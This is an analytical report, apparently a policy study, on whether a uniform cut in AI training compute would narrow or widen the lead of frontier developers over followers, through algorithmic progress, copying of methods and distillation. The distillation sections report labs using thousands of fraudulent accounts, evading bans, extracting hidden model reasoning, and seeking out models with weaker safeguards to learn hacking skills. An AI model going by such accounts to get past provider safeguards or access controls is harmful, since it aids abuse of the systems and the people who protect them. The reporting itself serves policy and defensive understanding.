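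Overall, a 90 percent cut would probably slow improvement in the best model without stopping it, while a 99 percent cut could nearly halt improvement for a year or more. None of the workarounds favours the follower by itself, because both sides can lengthen training runs, drop experiments and keep training their old models, and the leader has ten times the chips and a better model to start from.

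### Access for followers, performance for leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. Because the leader also benefits from this effect, it can stay ahead even as other developers gain the capabilities it reached first.

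In the formal model, a developer's spending and the price of hardware determine its compute budget, and that budget and the quality of its algorithms determine performance. Under a compute cut, hardware prices stop affecting performance, because cheaper chips save money but don't let a developer use more compute than the limit allows. Both effects then depend only on improvements in algorithms.

Suppose a new capability needs 200 units of effective compute, twice what the leader has, and methods improve sixfold a year. If compute keeps growing as before, the leader reaches the capability in about three months and the follower in twelve. If compute is instead cut by 90 percent and then stays fixed, and both train from scratch, the leader needs a twentyfold gain in methods, which takes 20 months, and the follower needs a two-hundredfold gain, which takes 35. The access effect still occurs,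 but the follower gets the capability nearly two years later than it would have without the cut. For a dangerous capability, this means more time before anyone has it, but also a longer period when only the leader does, fifteen months instead of nine.

Pilz and colleagues first assume constant spending, which is roughly what a cut would impose on compute. They then relax this assumption because large developers have raised their spending much faster than others, which has widened their lead. OpenAI's training cost rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the yearly increase in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI as of November 2026.

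If a leader is pulling away, an equal cut stops its lead from growing. Suppose the leader's compute had been growing fourfold a year and the follower's threefold. Two more years without a cut would have raised the ratio between them from ten to nearly eighteen, while the cut holds it at ten. Such a leader might well object to the cut, even though it leaves the current ratio unchanged. A leader whose rivals were growing faster would have reason to welcome it, because it would stop them from catching up.

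Where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers catch up. A cut postpones this, because followers gain less effective compute each year. (A standstill at the frontier may look like a ceiling, but the follower's own progress has stalled as well.)

Pilz and colleagues also drop the assumption that everyone gets better methods at the same time. Large developers hire more of the top researchers and publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and said almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Without copying, the ratio of effective compute would therefore be more likely to grow than to stay at ten.

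### When methods work better at larger scale

The calculations so far assume that better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance by a factor of 22,000. The MIT team changed the components of a small model one at a time and found that most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The combined improvement from all the changes was less than a factor of ten.

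They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at reaching a modest loss to 29 times at reaching a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, adds a factor of 3.7 and also helps more at larger scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain the team could account for.

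Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions are extrapolated up to 10²³. Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains much of the progress, particularly in a year when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports this with experiments that paired each year's public model recipe with each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, data improved efficiency 12-fold and model design 3.7-fold, at 10¹⁹ operations. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is far below the sixfold and tenfold estimates. Part of the difference could be scale, and part could be private data and reinforcement learning, which the experiments left out.

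Scale-dependence affects the waits in the table because some of what researchers record as progress in methods may really be growth in compute. Models with a "mixture of experts" design, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, are an example. With budgets growing as they have, their measured efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. The advantage over the LSTM rises only because the models get larger, not because anyone invents anything new, so it would stop rising if compute stopped growing.

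Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT result for pretraining as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A tenfold gap during a cut would last 68 months at the small-scale rate and 30 months at the frontier rate. The frontier rate is more relevant because a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, though somewhat less than GPT-4 used in 2023, is still millions of times what the MIT experiments used.

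In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) doubts that the problem is as serious for figures from inside the companies, because he guesses that the companies measure progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. His argument is reasonable, but the public estimates cover years of rapid growth in compute, so they could still be too high for a world in which compute has stopped growing, which pushes towards a longer lead.

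The ratio between leader and follower is more robust than the rate. Suppose a new method has a steeper power law than the old one, so that loss above the floor falls as B × C^(−β) instead of A × C^(−α), with β larger than α. Effective compute, E, is the amount that the old method would need for the same loss. Setting the two expressions equal gives

E = (A ÷ B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

The ratio of the leader's E to the follower's is therefore 10^(β/α), or about sixteen to one if β is 1.2 times α. In that case, a tenfold cut in both sides' chips reduces each side's effective compute, E, about sixteenfold, and the ratio between them stays the same.

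An equal cut can change the ratio between the two developers if a method works only above some compute threshold. Suppose a method doubles effective compute for anyone with at least 5 units and does nothing below that. Before the cut, the developers have 100 and 10 units, so both benefit and their effective compute is 200 and 20. After the cut, they have 10 and 1, so only the leader benefits and the ratio rises from 10 to 20. If the threshold is 50 units instead, only the leader benefits before the cut and neither does afterwards, so the ratio falls from 20 to 10. An equal cut can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on which developer's budget falls below the threshold.

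Sharp thresholds are a simplification, but some gains don't follow a power law. Chinchilla scaling made almost no difference at the sizes where researchers had tested the older rule, and its advantage emerged at larger sizes. That advantage has stayed below tenfold across much of the range that developers use, so a similar effect would shift the ratio but not overturn it.

Finding such methods may be harder than using them. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that helps at large scale can look only modestly useful, or even harmful, in small trials, and that limits on compute could therefore also slow discovery. After a 90 percent cut, the leader can still test an idea at 10 units, the size of the follower's old training runs, but the follower can test it only at 1 unit, where the benefit may not be visible.

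## How much followers gain by copying methods

A follower that can run only small trials can also learn what works at large scale by finding out what the leader does. How much copying would narrow the gap during a cut depends mostly on how much there is to copy and how much compute a follower needs to use it.

### How methods spread

Published papers are still an important way for followers to learn methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods it listed for DeepSeek-V3. The real share of borrowed methods is probably higher, because developers tend to cite their own work.

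Open models also spread methods, since anyone who downloads one can inspect its design, though not necessarily the data behind it. Sometimes methods spread this way by accident. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023 and led to a family of derivative models.

Methods can also spread through staff who change jobs. Trade secret law covers confidential information, but as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, it does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. An economic study, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), links hiring AI staff to productivity gains at their new employers, with larger gains when the staff come from firms with flat hierarchies. This is only indirect evidence of how fast a training method would reach a rival laboratory.

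Many of the researchers who move go to the leading developers. According to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Chinese researchers go to American laboratories for higher pay and access to much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers return to China, and *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists these returnees, along with espionage, among the ways Chinese laboratories benefit from American work.

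A follower can also reconstruct a method without any leak, once it knows the method works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Before a breakthrough, a team might spend a year on an idea that turns out to be worthless, but afterwards its rivals know the effort can pay off, and often roughly where to look.

### Three cases of followers catching up

In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with a system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind's full paper came out on the same day as the team's.

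The copy, RoseTTAFold, predicted protein shapes well but less accurately than AlphaFold 2. It scored 80.3 percent on the competition's proteins, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, about half as many as AlphaFold 2, and guesses that AlphaFold 2 made better use of its compute overall.

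OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, came out in September 2024, and several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little training. Even if the tenfold difference is right, copying doesn't explain all of it, because DeepSeek had efficient methods of its own and matched o1 only on some benchmarks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delay was probably longer than four months.

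Both cases are now old, and the leaders have become more guarded since. Kimi K3 is a more recent example, but it is harder to interpret. It is strong in web design, and scaling01 also found it at the frontier in writing the low-level programs that make models run fast on AI chips, a useful skill for anyone short of chips. The August 2026 essay *America First* argues that Kimi K3 is definitely borrowing something from American models, but it says the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and some of the borrowing is probably distillation rather than copied methods. The essay also notes that techniques pioneered in China have become central to American models.

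DeepSeek added reasoning to a model it already had, whereas the RoseTTAFold team trained a new system. A follower cut to a tenth of its compute could still add a copied training stage to its best existing model. Copying a design that requires pretraining from scratch would help much less, because the new model would start out far behind the old one.

### Why copying only partly offsets a tenfold compute gap

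Copying narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it than leaders do. Epoch AI gives three reasons for doubting that followers gain enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A compute cut would affect each reason differently.

Leaders also copy followers. The big laboratories follow the academic literature, hire from universities and can study every open model. This would probably help leaders more during a cut than it does now. Laboratories with little compute have a strong incentive to try risky ideas that save it, and DeepSeek has published several that worked. After a 90 percent cut, a leader that had ten times a follower's compute would have as much as the follower had before the cut, so it could use the follower's published methods at the scale they were designed for.

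Copying also takes time. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime. A cut helps the follower by slowing that progress. But training would also take the follower ten times as long, unless it trained a smaller model or added the method to one it already had.

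Followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if copying could replace research. During a cut, they would have a tenth as much compute for experiments. But an experiment with a borrowed method would be more likely to succeed than one with a new idea, because other developers have already ruled out many ideas that don't work. Copying could therefore make up a larger share of followers' work, even if they do less work overall.

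Research on other industries suggests that spillovers are moderate. Epoch AI cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. That figure doesn't translate directly into compute, but it is far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

### Copying from a leader that has slowed down

Today's lag shows how far a follower trails leaders that are moving at full speed. The important question for a slowdown, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, is how large the gap would be if the leaders slowed down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because China would have weaker models and algorithms to take.

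Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. A follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a, while copying closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops completely, a starting gap of G₀ takes this long to close:

months = ln(1 + δ × G₀ ÷ a) ÷ δ

Followers copy quickly at first, then more slowly as less remains to copy. If the leader stops, it therefore stays ahead for longer than the number of months it led by. In Gan's main example, a six-month lead lasts twelve months. This doubling is an assumption based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that the lead is four to eight months and that catching up would take about twelve. From those figures, Gan infers that copying supplies between 58 and 94 percent of the follower's progress, though nobody has measured that share.

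A uniform cut differs from this example because the leader keeps working, if slowly, and the follower loses compute too. It also makes sense to apply the formula only to the gap in methods, as copying can't close the gap in chips. Suppose that before the cut the follower kept a steady distance, with copying just making up for the leader's faster research. The cut then slows research on both sides to a fraction r of its old speed, and copying to a fraction q. The gap in methods moves towards

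new gap = (r ÷ q) × old gap

If copying slows as much as research, the gap stays the same. If copying slows less, the gap shrinks, though it never fully closes while the leader keeps making discoveries. If the cut hampers the follower's trials so much that copying slows more than research, the gap grows.

For a rough idea of the speed, take two of Gan's assumptions. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a 90 percent cut leaves research at 32 percent of its old speed and a 99 percent cut leaves it at 10 percent. Copying normally closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The table gives the share of the original gap in methods that would remain:

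| Effect of the cut on copying | 90% cut, one year | 90% cut, two years | 99% cut, one year | 99% cut, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slower | 51% | 37% | 35% | 17% |
| Half as fast | 83% | 74% | 62% | 42% |
| Slows as much as research | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so halving a fourfold advantage in methods leaves a twofold one. The top row applies only if copying needs no chips, which is hard to believe given the experiment budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about followers, since some copying needs few chips. Something like the middle row seems more plausible, but that is a guess. A better estimate would need evidence on how much compute it takes to develop and test a method.

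### How much compute new methods need

The best available evidence comes from Barnett, who catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the capacity of the researchers' hardware in operations per second.

Many important methods took little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. A tenth of the compute that went into Kimi K2.5 would be enough to run them more than 14,000 times. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware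 for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, took almost no operations but needed about 600 times the hardware capacity of the Transformer experiments.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the total operations used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. These caps are far tighter than the proposed cut, since a company with 100,000 chips would still have 1,000 after losing 99 percent.

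The study probably underestimates how much compute research takes. It counts only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed ideas and often the later work to confirm that a method works at scale. It also leaves out innovations that closed laboratories kept to themselves, and everything after pretraining. But researchers who are short of compute would run smaller experiments and drop bad ideas sooner, so some of the innovations that exceeded the caps might still have been possible under them. The study also treats all innovations as equally valuable, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

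Cutting a whole laboratory's compute also differs from capping one project's, because a laboratory with a tenth of its chips can run only about a tenth as many experiments, even if each one still fits.

Compute requirements have also grown quickly, by a factor of 2.5 a year excluding innovations that took negligible compute. Barnett projects that the median will reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028 if the trend continues. That is nearly twice a tenth of Kimi K2.5's compute, which would have been enough for all those Transformer experiments. During a cut, a follower could then struggle to repeat the experiments for even one median innovation, while a leader with ten times as much compute could still repeat them for a few.

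A compute cut narrows the gap in methods most when discovering a method takes a lot of compute and copying it takes little. This may well be true of the most recent methods, where the compute-intensive part is finding out which of many ideas works at scale, and a single well-informed employee can pass on the answer. If good ideas come mostly from thought and small trials, a cut hardly slows the leader's discoveries, so followers always have something new to copy and may not close the gap.

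### How much of the lead is secret method

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of models' performance comes from compute and how much from methods and data, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as a sum of four parts:

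log-odds of a correct answer = effect of compute + progress shared by everyone + effect of the developer + whatever is left over

At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between the two developers only 0.3. The remainder was minus 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

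Secret methods mattered more for small models. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Microsoft had one of the largest advantages, and its strength was in small models rather than the most capable ones. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same developer, so even a company with good methods doesn't apply them consistently.

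The figures for individual companies give a rough idea of how much there is to copy. OpenAI got about 4.6 times as much out of its compute as DeepSeek did, and 1.5 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen team, based on the coefficients of Mertens and colleagues. These estimates are very uncertain. The standard error for OpenAI is nearly as big as its estimated advantage, and in a smaller sample limited to large models, the ratio to DeepSeek is 4.2 but the ratio to Qwen is 24.

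Suppose the leader's methods are four times as good as the follower's and it has ten times the chips, so its effective compute is forty times as large. If the follower copied everything and the leader found nothing new, the ratio of their effective compute would fall to ten, which would close a little over a third of the gap in index points. If copying removed only a quarter of the advantage in methods, roughly as in the middle row of the table after two years of a 90 percent cut, the ratio would be about 28.

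Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real edge over China is having about nine times the compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. Freedom Frequency puts the compute advantage at about seven to one. On either figure, most of the lead comes from compute, which followers can't copy, and cutting everyone's compute by the same percentage would leave the ratio unchanged.

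Methods may matter more now than they did in this sample. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and when they added ten, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still most of it. They also relied on outside estimates for the compute of many closed models. But their measure of a developer's advantage includes private data, engineering skill and training on other models' outputs, which a departing employee can't simply explain to a new employer. If much of this knowledge stays private, followers could catch up more slowly, as Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge.

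Leaders publish little. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team studied all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point up to 2025. 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that more than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. OpenAI received nearly 40 percent of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers the study counted. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work, so it overstates how little they disclose. It also does not show change over time. The evidence of a decline comes more from comparisons such as the one between OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 and the very little it disclosed about GPT-4.

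Companies have little reason to be more open. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but 许 quotes the researcher Mohamed Abdalla as saying that nobody paid Google for the Transformer, although Google had patented parts of it. Stan reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

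Secrecy makes a follower's work harder, which would matter especially during a compute cut. In the model of innovation in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), people who can see the best existing solution can improve it in small steps, while everyone else has to surpass a solution they can't observe. A follower that can't see the leader's methods therefore has to make larger leaps and probably run more failed trials, and after the cut it would have only a tenth of its chips to run them on.

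Leaders could easily stop publishing papers when a cut began, unless the agreement behind the cut required them to publish. Keeping their researchers would be harder. A company that had lost most of its computing power would also lose much of its income, and any researchers it laid off would take what they had learned from years of large experiments to their next employer.

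## How much followers gain from leaders' models

A follower that can't hire a leader's researchers can still query the leader's models and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Secrecy about methods does little to stop this, because the follower doesn't need to know how the leader built the model. Distillation also gives the follower some of the capability that the leader used compute to develop, so if the leader's model is good enough, the follower might need only a tenth of the compute.

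### From prompts to a trained student

The follower starts with its own pretrained model. It gathers prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming or mathematics, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It saves the teacher's answers, along with the written reasoning if it can get it. A program can run the teacher's code or check a mathematical answer against a known solution, and the follower discards failures, duplicates and refusals. It then trains its own model, called the student, on the remaining data.

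The student works through each saved answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −(sum over tokens of log(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token))

so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Originally, as Epoch AI points out, distillation meant something richer. The student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, not just from the one it picked. A company can still do this with its own models or with open-weight ones, but an outsider who buys answers from a closed model normally gets only text.

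A teacher model can also critique or grade a student's work, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models compared two ways of using a teacher. A student trained on the teacher's finished answers scored 55.0 percent on a mathematics competition, while one that attempted the problems itself and had the teacher assess its attempts scored 74.4 percent. The second method used about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed.

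Training a student model on a teacher's saved answers takes far less compute than making the teacher. The teacher's developer used compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and many failed experiments. During reinforcement learning, a model may need dozens of attempts to solve a hard problem, and each attempt uses compute. The student can learn from a saved solution without repeating those attempts.

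The amount of text can be small, too. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model with 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, a student with 32 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations to learn from them, roughly one five-thousandth of the estimate for R1 itself. (This leaves out the student's own pretraining. Distillation is a cheap way to improve a good model, not a cheap way to get one from nothing.)

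### What students have gained

The R1 experiment dates from January 2025, which is old for this field, but it is still unusually clear because DeepSeek trained students of several sizes, all Alibaba Qwen2.5 models, from one teacher. AIME is a competition for strong American high school students, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

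| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score. On GPQA it scores 33.8 percent, and guessing among the four answers would give 25 percent. Epoch AI compared the students with ordinary models and found that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between the two tests, no single figure can describe it for capability in general.

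There is less evidence on broader capability. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that depend on recalling a lot of knowledge.

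Based on these cases, Epoch AI guessed in April 2026, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold but can't make up for a full tenfold gap. The cases are older than the guess. A proper test for the 2026 models would train the same student model twice, once with a leading model's outputs and once without. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" in its own research from fewer exchanges than Chinese companies have collected, but it has published no scores. There are good recent figures for how much followers collect, but hardly any for how much this improves their models.

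### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using them anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly aimed at coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and used the grades as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

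The September follow-up, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven companies and much larger volumes:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
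| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

SenseTime, the seventh, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

An exchange isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The amount of data also depends on the length of each exchange. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, using Nathan Lambert's suggestion of 10,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Even so, at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have collected as many exchanges in less than seven hours as DeepSeek had examples for the R1 students.

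Followers used leaders' models for research and engineering as well as for copying answers. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments and to research model architecture, and SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. A company that does this gets training data and uses less of its own computing power.

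Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the companies with high confidence, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. But outsiders can't check the traffic, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation.

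The American government has taken Anthropic's side. On 8 September, three federal agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies estimated that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. CyberScoop reports that the agencies regard distillation as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

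### What Kimi K3 owes to American models

The argument over dependence became most heated with Kimi K3. A week after Moonshot announced the model, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that the company had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers then objected that there was no evidence, and some of them pointed instead to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

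China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), calling the charge baseless and saying that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The spokesperson also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases, presumably because it leaves little room for copying. That argument is weak, because MiniMax switched teacher models in a day and training on the collected answers takes a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining does.

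Timing is more of a problem for Kratsios's specific claim. Fable 5 came out about five weeks before Kimi K3, so Fable's outputs could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic wrote in September that the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to its Opus models, and it named Fable only in connection with Zhipu. The general charge that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs has much better support, including 3.4 million exchanges before the end of February and millions more from May.

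The other clues are weak. According to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, users noticed in January that the earlier Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, but a model could also pick up the name from text on the web. Analysts have compared the words that different models overuse, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this method, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

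Kimi K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding suggests that Moonshot did more than imitate. A follower can beat the teacher's average by imitating only the best of several answers, but a consistent lead is harder to explain that way. DeepSeek's models are also hard to explain by distillation alone. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that DeepSeek had some of China's most powerful models despite only 150,000 detected exchanges. The 12.1 million exchanges from July weaken that argument for DeepSeek's future models, but not for V4 Pro, which was already out by May. Both counts include only exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected.

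There is no agreed measure of how much followers depend on leaders' models. In August, *America First* proposed measuring the share of a non-American model's abilities that comes from public American models, but this remains a proposal. The evidence is therefore consistent with a wide range of views, including both governments' positions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) forecasts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from several months now, by blocking both distillation and illicit access to chips. That would make the two channels very important together, but Anthropic has a stake in the issue, and the forecast doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of chip access.

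### Limits, laws and defences

Even unlimited access to a leader's models wouldn't give a follower all of their abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Lambert argues that a model typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings. Teacher models can lower the cost of this training by writing tasks and grading attempts, but the follower still has to build the environments and run the training on its own chips.

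The law gives leaders limited protection against distillation. Sokhansanj argues that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated text, because nobody is its author, and that distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj conceded in July that the trade secret question would be different if distillers obtained full private reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic has since provided some evidence, saying in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to reveal reasoning that it normally shows only in summary.

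Sokhansanj considers the most promising route to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which could apply when someone uses false accounts to evade a ban. A bill that would allow sanctions passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April. These measures do little against a company in China that has no American assets. Distillation is also common among American companies, and Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

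Companies rely more on technical defences. Anthropic looks for networks of related accounts, blocks requests that look like data collection, shows summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and makes users it finds suspicious verify their identity. But banned users return through other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

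Keeping a model off the market works better. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners and has seen no distillation attempts against it or its successor, Mythos 5. When Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, which is on sale but well guarded, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. A follower needs only one good model to learn from, so how well distillation works may depend on the least careful leader.

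### What changes during a cut

The measured lead already reflects whatever followers gain from distillation, so subtracting that gain would count it twice. Leaders have ten times the chips and methods four times as good, which gives them a forty-to-one lead in effective compute. If "several times" means a fourfold gain from distillation, that reduces the lead to ten to one, which roughly fits the lag seen in practice. Both factors of four are rough estimates, so the match is weak evidence for either. A compute cut would narrow the lead through distillation only if it made distillation work better than it does now.

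A uniform compute cut might help followers gain more from leaders' models, because those models would improve more slowly. Normally a follower collects answers from a model that the leader will replace within months. After a 90 percent cut, the best model in the world might stay the same for a year or more, so a follower would have longer to find and fix its own model's weaknesses by comparing the two. Imitation can bring the follower close to the leader's level, but to go further it would need its own discoveries and reinforcement learning, with a tenth of its old chips.

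If a follower that trailed by seven months halved the gap in index points during the first year, its lag in months would still grow to more than fifteen, because the leaders would have made no progress that year. The gap in points more accurately reflects what the follower's model can do.

Answers that followers had already saved from leaders' models would also stay useful for longer. Such a collection normally becomes outdated as better models come out, but during a cut it would remain close to the best available. States would probably negotiate for months before a cut, and followers would have a strong incentive to collect as many answers as they could in that time. At Alibaba's peak rate, a follower would collect about 90 million exchanges in a month.

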